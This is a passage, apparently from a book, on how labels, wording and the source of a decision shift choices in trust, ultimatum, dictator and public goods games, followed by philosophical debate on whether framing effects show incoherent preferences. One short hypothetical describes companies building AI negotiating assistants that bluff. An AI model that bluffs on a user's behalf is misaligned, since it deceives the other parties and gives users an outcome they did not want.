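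Participants played five games: a trust game, an ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a coordination game. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates, but a lone cooperator gets very little. In the coordination game, both players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five. The table shows the averages for about 1,940 people who knew who was deciding.

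| Choice | Human decides for partner | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returns after receiving money, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

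The gaps for trust and for the prisoner's dilemma are about the size of an ordinary label effect. Because each person answered for both kinds of partner, the test statistics can also be used to estimate roughly how many people changed their answer. For the trust decision, about 30% did, with about 21% sending money only when a human decided and 9% only when ChatGPT did. The average gap was only 12 points because people switched in both directions, although some of those switches may have been careless answers.

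The reasons for the gap probably differ between decisions. Kindness plays no part in choosing a planet, so the drop in the coordination game must come from doubts about what ChatGPT would pick. Those doubts were justified, since ChatGPT rarely picked the planet chosen most often. Doubts about ChatGPT could also explain the drop in trust and in the stag hunt, as participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). Such doubts were wrong in the stag hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated, but participants received no feedback that would have shown them this.

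People returned 8% less money to a partner whose trusting move came from ChatGPT. Expectations cannot explain this, because people decided what to return on the assumption that the money had already arrived. A human partner would still receive whatever they sent back, so the difference may be that no human had chosen to trust them. The drop was much smaller than in the Zurich experiment, where rewards fell by almost four-fifths when dice replaced a person, so people seem to have treated ChatGPT's move more like a human choice than a roll of the dice.

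The last row also conflicts with the earlier ultimatum experiments. Responders demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human, whereas Sanfey's participants were much more lenient towards a computer. Refusing ChatGPT's offer took money from a person, but refusing the computer's offer in Sanfey's experiment did not. That could explain much of the earlier leniency, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

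Dvorak and colleagues summarised most of the decisions in an index of how far people's choices helped the pair earn money. Without the personality questionnaire, the index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over the partner's decisions at random, and from 0.71 to 0.63 when the partner could choose whether to delegate. The larger drop suggests that people may respond to the decision to delegate as well as to ChatGPT. But people's choices that measured concern for others did not differ significantly depending on whether the partner had delegated or ChatGPT had taken over at random. Adapting ChatGPT to the partner's personality made no detectable difference either.

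The most puzzling result is that the index did not fall when people did not know whether a human or an AI was deciding. It was 0.71, as high as for a known human, although players delegated 41% of their decisions and other players expected a good deal of delegation. If people had weighed up the two possibilities, the index should have been between the values for each, at about 0.68. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people in doubt behave as if they are dealing with a human.

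The way the researchers asked the question may also explain the gap. People who knew the source gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT in the same game, which may have suggested to them that the answers ought to differ. People who did not know the source gave only one answer, so they did not have this contrast in front of them. Asking one group about a human and another about ChatGPT would show how much of the gap depends on the contrast.

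### Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used separate groups for human and AI partners. In 2021 they recruited 600 people in Japan to play either a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma once, with a human or an AI agent, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. The instructions described the AI as sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in much the way humans are.

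In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Second players therefore knew when they chose that the first player had trusted them.

| Cooperation | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First player, United States | 74% | 78% |
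| First player, Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The American participants trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a human, but took advantage of its trust much more often than a human's. Dvorak's participants, who were mostly typical of the British public in age, gender and education, trusted ChatGPT less than a human but repaid its trust almost as well. Who received the money may again explain part of the difference. ChatGPT was playing for a person who would be paid, while the Americans learned only that the AI could earn points.

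Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan cooperate equally with AI and human partners. Their prisoner's dilemma results fit that conclusion well, but their trust game results are less clear. Second players showed a 10-point gap, which was not statistically significant with only about 70 people in each group. The margin of error is roughly 16 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 26 points. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is much stronger.

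The Americans and the Japanese were recruited through different sites at different times, so they may have differed in more than nationality. But the games and instructions were the same apart from language and currency, and neither country's instructions mentioned a person who would lose money if the AI did. Both groups therefore had the same excuse to exploit the AI, and the Americans used it more. On a scale from 0 to 6, players who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

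## Whether labels change wants or expectations

Someone who cooperates in the Community Game and defects in the Wall Street Game does not necessarily want different things on the two occasions, because the name of a game can influence her in at least three ways. It can change what she wants, meaning how much she values each outcome, including what the other player earns and how she feels about her own part in it. It can change what she expects the other player to do. It can also change which norm she thinks applies, meaning which shared rule about how people should behave in that kind of situation. If the name changes only her expectations, her preferences are stable, and she chooses differently because she expects the other player to act differently.

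### How a forecast can reverse a choice

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Suppose a player would feel bad about defecting on someone who cooperated, and that this feeling costs her 3 points' worth of satisfaction. The outcomes are then worth this much to her:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **She defects** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |

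Defecting earns her 1 point whatever the other player does. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns her 3*p* points on average, so she should cooperate whenever *p* is above one third. Suppose she thinks *p* is 25% in the Wall Street Game and 50% in the Community Game. She then expects cooperating to earn her 0.75 points in the Wall Street Game and 1.5 in the Community Game, so she defects in the first and cooperates in the second, even though the payoff table is the same for both.

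A change in wants could produce the same switch. If exploiting a cooperator lowers her satisfaction by *g* points, she should cooperate when *p* is above 1/*g*. If her expectation stays at 25% under both names but the Community name raises *g* from 3 to 5, the threshold falls from 33% to 20%, and she cooperates. A change of norm could do the same, if she thinks that people owe each other cooperation in a community but not on a stock exchange. *g* then changes because a different rule seems relevant, although she cares about following rules as much as before. An experimenter who sees only simultaneous choices cannot tell these explanations apart.

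Expectations matter even more when both players feel this way, because each then does best by matching what they expect the other to do, whether that is cooperating or defecting. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, illustrate this with two games that differ only in name. In both, two players who choose *a* get 9 each, and two who choose *b* get 7 each. If they choose differently, the one who picked *b* gets 8 and the other gets nothing. People might well choose *b* in "the let's get 7 game" and *a* in "the let's get 9 game", simply because the name suggests to both players what the other will choose.

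### Taking the guess away

Now suppose the players move in turn, and the player in the example goes second. If the first player has cooperated, cooperating is worth 3 points to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates. If the first player has defected, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1, so she defects. She already knows the first player's move, so a name that works only by changing expectations about that move should not affect her.

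A name for the game that changed the second player's wants would still change her choice. Suppose she sees the first player cooperate, and exploiting a cooperator bothers her as much as losing half a point under one name and 3 points under the other. Cooperating is worth 3 points to her under either name, while defecting is worth 3.5 under the first and 1 under the second, so she would defect under the first name and cooperate under the second.

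The first player still has to guess whether the second will repay her. But if she believes the name doesn't affect second players, it shouldn't affect her either.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) ran this test in *Social framing effects*. When both players chose at once, the Community name produced the 18.5-point rise in cooperation already described. The difference disappeared when the players moved in turn, and also when only one of them controlled her own move. The researchers conclude that the name changes people's beliefs rather than their preferences. In their view, it helps people coordinate, as in the game of sevens and nines, but does not trigger a desire to cooperate.

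In the version with only one player in control, a name that made people keener to return kindness would have no effect, because the other player cannot choose her move and so cannot be kind. The Zurich dice experiment suggests that people do reward a gift much less when nobody chose to give it. The sequential version avoids this problem because the second player responds to a move that a person chose.

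However, both results are failures to find a difference, and they could have missed a small one. If about half of people cooperate, an experiment needs nearly 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. In the sequential game, the most informative participants are second players who have seen a cooperative move, and they will be far fewer than the total number of participants. Changed wants are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 18.5 points, but they could explain a few.

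### Dictators

In the dictator game, one player divides money with another who has no move, so the dictator has even less to guess about. Dreber and colleagues (2013) tried different names for the game in three large experiments, in a laboratory and online, and detected no effect. Waeber (2021), in *Investigating Dishonesty*, presents this result alongside Ellingsen's, as evidence from a different game supporting the same conclusion.

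The dictator game tests a slightly different want. It measures how generous people are to someone who has done nothing for them, whereas the player in the worked example only minds exploiting a person who cooperates. A name could in principle change how people feel about letting down a cooperator without changing their general generosity. The dictator experiments cannot rule that out, so the sequential game is the more important test.

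Waeber also looked at honesty, where one person's report does not depend on anybody else's move. In her online experiment, 135 students looked up a digit and received as many Swiss francs as the digit they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some took the digit from a stock market index and others from a random number generator. Both groups exaggerated, the stock market group no more than the other. She paid another 95 people to guess what the students had reported, and they did not expect the stock market to make people less honest. With 135 students, though, the margin of error on the difference in average reports is about 0.9 francs, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect.

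### What other people expect of you

Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that a game's name might change how much a dictator gives without changing what he wants. Suppose he has $1,000 to divide in either "the let's split a grand game" or "the German tipping game", and he hates to give people less than they expect. He may hand over half in the first game and small change in the second, because he thinks that is what the recipient expects. In both games he wants to avoid disappointing the recipient. They call this desire guilt aversion, and it depends on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe.

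They work out what guilt aversion would mean in a public goods game with three players, who each have 20 tokens. A player gets back half of each token she contributes to the common project, so she loses half a token. Suppose she also feels *γ* tokens' worth of guilt for each token by which she falls short of what she thinks the others expect. If *γ* is below one half, she should contribute nothing. If it is above one half, she should contribute exactly what she thinks they expect, and any wording that changes what she thinks they expect will change her contribution by the same amount.

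Dufwenberg and colleagues ran this game with 255 people in Bonn. This was the German part of the study that found opposite effects of the word "community" in Germany and Switzerland. The instructions referred to either "the experiment" or "the community experiment", and described the choice as either giving tokens to the project or taking them from it. After deciding, participants guessed what the other two had contributed and what the other two had guessed, and earned €20 for each exactly correct guess.

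The wording had a clearer effect on expectations than on contributions. People expected others to contribute about 8 tokens when they read about giving in an unnamed experiment, but only a little over 4 when they read about taking in a community experiment. Excluding people who ignored others' expectations altogether, those who thought others expected more also contributed more. But under every wording, 28% to 32% of participants thought others expected something from them and still contributed nothing.

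This supports the idea that wording changes expectations. It is weaker evidence that expectations change contributions, because participants stated their beliefs after making their decisions. Someone who has just kept all her tokens may justify her choice by thinking that everyone expected her to do so.

### An experiment whose conclusion changed

The same difficulty affects an experiment on leadership that researchers first reported as support for the expectations account. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a working paper, describes a repeated game in which some players contribute before others. The experimenters called it either the Wall Street game or the Community game, and called the players either leaders and followers or first and second movers. Players contributed more under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual pattern. The difference disappeared once the analysis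 accounted for what players believed about others' contributions and beliefs, and the researchers concluded that names work through beliefs rather than preferences.

The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It reports two studies with the same four combinations of words. Contributions were lower in one of the four, the Community game with first and second movers, mainly because first movers contributed less and second movers then did the same. Contributions were again closely related to beliefs, but this time the effect of the wording remained after Cartwright and Drouvelis controlled for them. The working paper is therefore no longer good evidence that expectations explain the whole effect of the wording.

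The published result isn't good evidence of changed wants either, because adjusting for stated beliefs can mislead in both directions. Suppose a name's only effect is to make people more generous. Generous people often assume that others are generous too, so their stated expectations rise along with their contributions. The adjustment then wrongly attributes some of the effect to expectations. Now suppose the name changes only expectations, but people report them carelessly. The adjustment removes only part of the effect, and the rest looks like a change in wants.

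An experimenter can avoid this by changing expectations directly. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling told players what other people commonly contribute, and this made a bigger difference than which of two names they gave the game. So expectations can move contributions by as much as a name does, although telling players what most people do may also affect what they think they ought to do.

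### Words that change how much people give

Wording also affects people in the dictator game, where the other player makes no decision, which suggests that names do more than change guesses about the other player. In *Mine or ours?*, Bergh and Wichardt (2022) randomly assigned 276 students in a first-year economics course at Lund University in Sweden to one of three versions of the game's instructions. Experimenters already used all three, and none had been designed as a frame. Before deciding, the students said whether the task was about how much of her own money person A should give, or about how to divide 100 kronor (roughly $10) between two people.

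| What the instructions say about person A | Saw the task as dividing money | Average given, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 100 kronor and can keep "his/her money" or give some away | 48% | 35 |
| Gets 100 kronor and has the task of distributing it | 63% | 39 |
| Has the task of distributing 100 kronor | 70% | 52 |

The 4-kronor difference between the first two versions could easily be chance. The jump to 52 in the last version is too large for that, and the only change from the middle version is that the instructions no longer begin by giving A the money.

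Bergh and Wichardt explain this with a formula for the total value a person gets from choosing *s*:

*U*(*s*) = *u*(*s*) + Σ *p*ₖ*f*ₖ(*s*)

Here *u* is the value of the money, and each *k* is a kind of situation the person might be in. The term *f*ₖ(*s*) is how good or bad it feels to choose *s* in that situation, given its norms, and *p*ₖ is the probability she assigns to being in that situation. Suppose a student can keep all 100 kronor or split them evenly with another person. Keeping everything would feel as bad as losing 100 kronor if the money is for both people, but would feel fine if it is hers. She should split it when she thinks it more likely than not that the money is for both. An instruction that mentions "his/her money" can push that probability below one half.

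Bergh and Wichardt describe this as a context-dependent change in preferences. But in their formula the wording changes only *p*ₖ, while the value of money and the feelings attached to each situation stay the same. One could equally say that the student's preferences are stable and she is unsure which situation she is in.

Their data fit the explanation only loosely. Students who saw the task as dividing money gave 44 kronor on average, and the rest gave 35. The last version raised the share who saw it that way by 22 percentage points over the first. That shift would explain about 2 kronor of the 17-kronor gap, which is 22% of the 9-kronor difference. A question with two main answers is a crude measure of how people understand a task, so the explanation may account for more of the gap than this. An average of 52 also means some students gave more than half, which a norm of equal sharing does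 not explain. The experimenters paid out on only 20 of the answer sheets, and students may have been freer with money they probably would not receive.

A larger body of evidence comes from experiments that change who starts with the money. In a taking game, the recipient starts with it and the dictator may take any of it, so the possible final amounts are the same as in the usual dictator game, or giving game. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients with 35.5% of the money in taking games and 27.5% in giving games. The difference is 0.26 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of two contrasting names in a two-player game, although the dictator does not have to predict what another player will do.

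Detecting that average effect of 0.26 standard deviations takes about 460 people if each sees only one version. Flage lists 479 people for Dreber's comparison of giving and taking, which found no effect, but only 48 for the dictator experiment by Goerg and colleagues. The small sample may explain much of why Goerg and colleagues found no effect on dictators.

Dictators may take less of someone else's money than they would keep if it were theirs for several reasons. They may feel a loss more keenly when the money starts out as theirs. They may also stick with whatever division they start from, because changing it takes an active decision. A third possibility, which fits best with a norm, is that people think taking someone's money is worse than not giving them any. Krupka and Weber (2013) found that people judge taking to be less socially acceptable even when everyone ends up with the same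 amounts. In an experiment by Korenok and colleagues (2018), most dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with identical payoffs, and they would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. People who pay to avoid an act presumably have a real and fairly steady dislike of it, and the two games differ in whether they have to perform it.

People reading the same words can also apply different norms. In *Rhetoric matters*, Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) described dictator games either neutrally or in the politically charged language of taxes. The tax wording led Democrats to prefer equal outcomes and made Republicans reluctant to redistribute. It changed both groups' ideas of what was appropriate as well as their choices. These shifts could cancel out in the average for a mixed sample. Dreber's null results for names are also averages, so they don't rule out that some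 dictators gave more under a particular name and others gave less.

### Measuring wants separately

In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold and colleagues tried to measure wants, expectations and contributions in the same people, 188 participants in Zurich. The session was titled the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or simply the Game, and participants had to enter the title on the computer before they started, which showed that they had noticed it.

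Participants first answered 15 questions about dividing real money between themselves and a stranger. The answers measure how much weight a person puts on someone else's earnings compared with their own, and no other player's move can affect the result. Scores were similar under the Community and Wall Street names, which is the most direct evidence that a name does not change people's general concern for others.

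Participants then played a public goods game once, in groups of four with 20 points each. They contributed an average of 11.2 points under the Community name and 11.5 under the Wall Street name, and they expected others to contribute 10.6 and 11.0, respectively. The margin of error on the difference in contributions is about 2.6 points, so a label effect of ordinary size could have gone undetected.

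They also stated what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Like the second player in a sequential game, they took the others' behaviour as given. Surprisingly, people were slightly more generous here under the Wall Street name than under the Community name. Bernold and colleagues treat this as a sign that names may affect willingness to cooperate even when beliefs are held fixed. But the difference only just reached statistical significance and was one of six comparisons between names, so chance is a more likely explanation.

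A clear difference appeared only when participants played ten more rounds, with new groups each time and feedback after every round.

| Name | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, all rounds | Expected from others, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Environment | 11.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Game | 10.4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Wall Street | 10.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Most of the change under the Community name came from people whose earlier answers had shown a strong concern for others. They contributed 76% of their points in round 1 and still contributed 67% in round 10. Under the Wall Street name, similar people's contributions fell from 49% to 29%. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name made people who already cared about others more likely to act on that concern, rather than making anyone care more. In the one-off game, too, concern for others correlated strongly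 with contributions under the Community name (0.64) but only weakly under the Wall Street name (0.21).

A fourth possibility is that a name might change how much a want counts in a decision without changing the want itself, but the evidence for this is weak. Once the analysis includes what people expected of others, the two names no longer differ clearly in how strongly concern for others predicts a one-off contribution. The ten rounds also provide less information than they seem to, because each name had only two sessions and everyone in a session kept meeting the same pool of people. A few early defectors could have discouraged a whole session, so the comparison between Community and Wall Street is closer to two groups against two than to 48 people against 48. Expectations in later rounds also reflect what players have just seen, so it is impossible to tell whether they caused the decline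 or followed it.

### What follows for asking people what they want

Expectations probably explain most of the effect of a two-player game's name. The sequential game is the best test of this, and the direct measure of concern for others gives a consistent result. But expectations do not explain every effect of labels. The moral labels that Mieth and colleagues used made people punish defectors more often, even though they had already seen the other player's move. Words about ownership, taking and tax also affect people who have nobody's behaviour to predict. Norms are the most plausible explanation for those cases, but no experiment described here cleanly distinguishes applying a different norm from coming to want something different.

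Anyone who asks a person what she wants should therefore check whether her answer depends on what she thinks other people will do. The player in the worked example says she would cooperate in the Community Game and defect in the Wall Street Game, which looks like an unstable preference. But when asked how she would respond to each possible move, she says that under either name she would cooperate with someone who cooperates and defect against someone who defects. These answers describe her wants, while her original answers combined her wants with a forecast of what the other player would do. This check does not help with the disease problem, which has no other player, or with a dictator who isn't sure whose money he is dividing.

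Mistaking a forecast for a want can also make the forecast come true. If researchers asked people whether an AI assistant that negotiates for them should bluff, many might say yes only because they expect everyone else's assistant to bluff, even though they would much prefer that none did. A company that treated these answers as wants would build assistants that bluff, and these people would get the outcome they expected but did not want.

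## When two descriptions present the same choice

Asking a person how she would respond to each possible move separates her wants from her forecast. If her answer still changes with the wording, it is tempting to conclude that she has no stable preference to report. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. A coherent preference ranks outcomes, not descriptions of outcomes.
2. The two descriptions present the same outcomes.
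3. People choose one option under one description and the other option under the other description.
4. Therefore, these people have no coherent preference between the outcomes.

The argument also assumes that people choose what they prefer, apart from occasional slips. Experiments like those on labels and sources mainly test whether people choose differently when the description changes. Experiments can less easily settle whether the outcomes are really the same, or whether preferences have to ignore descriptions.

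### What a change of choice establishes

When each person in a study sees only one wording, the results can show that some people have incoherent preferences, but not who those people are. The others may have coherent preferences.

Someone whose choice changes with the wording doesn't necessarily have contradictory preferences. Standard theories of rational choice require preferences to be complete: for any two options, a person either prefers one or values both equally. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, doubt that rationality demands this. Someone may value a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10 without having an exact price at which she would be indifferent. If she takes the mug over $7 under one wording and the $7 over the mug under another, neither choice is a mistake, because she doesn't rank either option above the other. She could still lose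 money through a series of such choices, for instance by selling the mug for $6 on Monday and buying it back for $9 on Tuesday.

### What listeners learn from a choice of words

The claim that two descriptions present the same outcomes usually rests on arithmetic. If 90% of patients survive, 10% die. But Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. They say information leaks when the listener can infer something relevant to her choice from which description the speaker chose, and they call two descriptions information equivalent only if she can infer nothing of this kind.

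*Framing Effects*, a reference entry by the same two psychologists, gives the example of research and development teams. People allocate more money to a team when they read its success rate than when they read the equivalent failure rate. But speakers are more likely to mention the success rate when a team generally impresses them, so hearing it gives people a reason to think well of the team beyond the number itself.

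How much a listener should infer from a description depends on how speakers usually talk. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the existing one and half are worse. Doctors quote the survival rate for 70% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and the mortality rate for the rest. Out of 100 treatments, patients hear a survival rate for 35 better ones and 20 worse ones, so a treatment described by its survival rate has a 64% chance of being better. They hear a mortality rate for 15 better ones and 30 worse ones, so a treatment described that way has a 33% chance. A patient who doesn't know how well the existing treatment works would be right to think more highly of the new one when the doctor quotes its survival rate.

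The philosopher Neil Levy similarly argues in *Framing provides reasons* (2022) that a frame is implicit testimony from the speaker, which a rational listener should take into account.

Leakage gives people a good reason to respond to wording, but they may be responding for another reason. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two explanations of why people prefer ground beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". One is that "lean" brings better things to mind. The other is that people take "75% lean" to imply that beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" to imply that it is usually less fatty. Both explanations predict the same preference, but their predictions should differ when shoppers already know how the beef compares with other beef. The second explanation then predicts a weaker preference because shoppers have less to infer from the label, whereas the first does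 not, because "lean" still sounds better than "fat".

In framing experiments, the experimenter assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the option. Participants don't know this and may interpret the wording as they would in an ordinary conversation. If they do, their preferences could be entirely stable, and the wording would have misled them about the facts. A difference in their answers therefore shows that preferences are unstable only if the two descriptions present the same outcomes and give participants the same evidence about those outcomes.

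Sher and McKenzie leave open whether leakage matters for the disease problem. Readers are told to treat the estimated consequences as exact, so they have little left to infer about the number of deaths. They might still take the phrase "200 people will be saved" as a hint that the writer favours that programme.

### When the same money is a different outcome

Even a person with full information may deny that two outcomes are the same. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, which explores this. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would also rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences seem to violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also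 prefers A to C.

Maurice has an explanation. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. He doesn't think it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is Rome. "Staying at home" therefore covers two outcomes, and his full ranking, from best to worst, is:

- staying at home after turning down Rome
- visiting Rome
- going mountaineering
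- staying at home after turning down the mountains

This ranking contains no circle. The step that removed the circle was deciding whether to count one outcome or two, which philosophers call the individuation of outcomes.

One can defend some label effects in the same way. Betraying a partner and beating an opponent may be different outcomes even if both earn 4 points. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks economists often misrepresent what people value by defining outcomes only as bundles of goods, when people also care about things such as what their choice leaves for others.

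But this defence can excuse any inconsistency. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each company when he sees it next to another. If he may treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as two outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular either. A student who reversed her choice in the disease problem could likewise say that 400 deaths are a different outcome when the page mentions survivors. If such distinctions are always allowed, nobody can violate transitivity or invariance.

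Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier, and he looks for it in whatever makes an outcome better or worse. If staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Herb seems to have none, because the shares he turns down don't affect the return on the ones he buys.

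This reply requires someone to judge which reasons are good. Broome accepts this and uses it to argue against a view that goes back to David Hume, that a preference can be irrational only if it conflicts with other preferences or rests on a false belief. Filipović objects that Broome's rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would feel silly staying home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's feelings about car companies don't. If it doesn't count, we need to explain why cowardice does. Filipović thinks we can apply the rule only if we already know which preferences are rational. He suggests giving up fine distinctions between outcomes and accepting that transitivity is required only in some areas of life.

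James Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains. If he does, he should prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, over going mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. If he doesn't care, or hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, Dreier considers them irrational.

Mamou replies that this question can miss good reasons. His character Mauricette has the same circle of preferences, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason concerns two ways of visiting Rome, so asking her about two ways of staying at home would not uncover it. One could ask her about every such pair, but she would then have to answer many questions about choices that can never arise.

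### Valuing one thing in two ways

Broome defends Maurice by dividing one outcome into two. In *Frame It Again* (2020), José Luis Bermúdez instead keeps a single outcome and argues that a person can rationally value it differently under two frames. He therefore rejects the premise that a coherent preference ranks outcomes rather than descriptions.

In one example, Macbeth would rather fulfil his duty to King Duncan than murder him. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. But he knows that he must murder the king to take the throne. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, contrasts this with someone who has different beliefs about the morning star and the evening star because she doesn't realise that they are the same planet.

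Bermúdez calls preferences like Macbeth's quasi-cyclical. He thinks they can be rational as long as the frames don't contradict each other or depend on false beliefs. In his view, some reasons have their full force only within a frame, so a person who switches to a neutral description may no longer feel them. He takes Macbeth's remorse after the murder as a sign that Macbeth still held both preferences.

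Dohrn replies that preferences are supposed to guide action. If Macbeth kills Duncan after careful thought and with all the facts, he doesn't prefer to spare him, however much he wishes he could. Francesco Guala, another critic, also sees a conflict between desires, which a person has to resolve before she has a preference. Macbeth's remorse could then come from the desire he didn't act on, or from a later change of mind. Dohrn adds that even if some reasons move people only within a frame, it doesn't follow that preferences depend on frames, because those reasons might not influence what people prefer.

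Dohrn acknowledges that the dispute could come down to how each side uses the word "preference". Sher and McKenzie describe similar conflicts without attributing two opposed preferences to anyone. They discuss Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. The man ranks the options one way as a son and the other way as a citizen, and has no higher principle to reconcile them. His preference is therefore incomplete, and a description that draws attention to one duty may lead him to choose it. Sher and McKenzie think he needs to consider both points of view to understand what is at stake.

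The critics' use of "preference" is more practical for anyone trying to find out what a person wants, since two opposed preferences don't show what to do for that person. But Bermúdez has a point about neutral wording. If a questionnaire asked Macbeth to choose between "outcome 1" and "outcome 2", he would give a single answer, but perhaps only because the wording hid what troubled him.

Bermúdez's defence probably covers few of the standard framing experiments. Duty and courage are different reasons, but "75% lean" doesn't seem to give any reason that "25% fat" doesn't, except through leakage. In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) thinks that the defence extends further than Bermúdez assumes, and that moral reasons may explain people's responses to the disease problem. People who saw all four of the problem's programmes together still rated them differently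 on fairness.

### Showing both descriptions together

Dreier's question suggests a practical test, in which the experimenter shows the person both descriptions, points out what they have in common, and asks whether she would stand by choosing differently. If she would, she may see a difference that the experimenter overlooked. Her endorsement isn't enough by Broome's standard, because Herb would stand by his choices too. But the test at least lets her explain herself before someone else decides she is confused.

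Suppose a trustee in the trust game reads both the "partner" and the "opponent" instructions, and learns that the stranger and the amount he sent would be the same under either. She might say that the word shouldn't matter, since an experimenter chose it and the stranger promised her nothing. Or she might say that if the stranger had also read "partner", he would have trusted her as a partner, and keeping his money would let him down. By Broome's standard, this second reason looks like a justifier if the stranger did read the same word, but a much weaker one if he didn't.

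However, a trustee who has read both sheets knows she is dealing with a stranger whom an experimenter has labeled both "partner" and "opponent", so she may no longer feel whatever obligation the word "partner" created. Asking people to choose between two real games avoids some of this difficulty. Korenok's dictators were willing to give up money to avoid a taking game, which is better evidence that they stand by the difference than if they had simply said so.

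Sher and McKenzie begin *Framing Effects and Rationality* with experiments in which people rate a treatment more favourably when told how many patients are alive after five years than when told how many have died. Hardly anyone would defend this difference, and a patient who sees both figures will probably say that her rating should be the same either way.

But when the patient sees both figures, the doctor's choice of words no longer gives her a clue. She may then reject a difference between her answers that was reasonable when she had heard only one figure. Asking her what she thought the doctor meant can help. If she says he sounded worried, she may have had the same preference all along but different evidence about the treatment each time. If she can't recall inferring anything, leakage is less likely, though people often draw conclusions from a conversation without noticing.

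People seem most likely to defend treating identical offers differently when one comes from a rival. A negotiator might reject a rival's ceasefire plan but say she would accept the same text from an ally, reasoning that the rival probably knows of some hidden drawback. One can then ask what she would do if an adviser she trusted had checked the plan and found none. If she would accept it, her preference about the terms is stable and she was using the source as evidence. If she would still refuse because accepting would strengthen the rival at home, the two offers lead to different outcomes.

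The test cannot show whether her distrust is proportionate, since she could endorse a small or an enormous discount for the same reason. It can also miss a source effect entirely. Cohen's students denied that their party had influenced them, so they might well have said the name made no difference even if they had seen the same welfare policy under each party's name.

A safety campaign can tell drivers that wearing a seat belt improves their chances of surviving a crash, or that not wearing one reduces them. *Framing Effects* reports that people comply with such requests more often when they hear about the disadvantages of not complying. That wording might suggest that the speaker considers the matter urgent, but Sher and McKenzie leave open whether such leakage explains the effect.

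A driver who saw both messages would probably say that she should do the same thing in either case, and with seat belts it is fairly clear what that is. But suppose her employer asks her to work an extra weekend. She would agree if he described what the team would gain if she worked, and refuse if he described what the team would lose if she didn't. She may be sure that her answer should not depend on the description and still not know whether to agree. If she answers according to the description she read first, the order of the descriptions is acting as another frame.

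## Absent, constructed and distorted preferences

The employee whose answer depends on which description she read first could be in one of three positions. She may have no view about working the weekend and say yes or no only because her employer is waiting. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. She may form a view while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. That view is a constructed preference. Or she may have decided long ago to keep her weekends free, but agree because her employer's talk of what the team would gain flusters her. The question has then distorted a settled preference.

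A better question would help only if she has a settled preference. If she has no view, she needs time or information. If she forms her view on the spot, she might form a different one next week, however well her employer words the question.

### Answers with no view behind them

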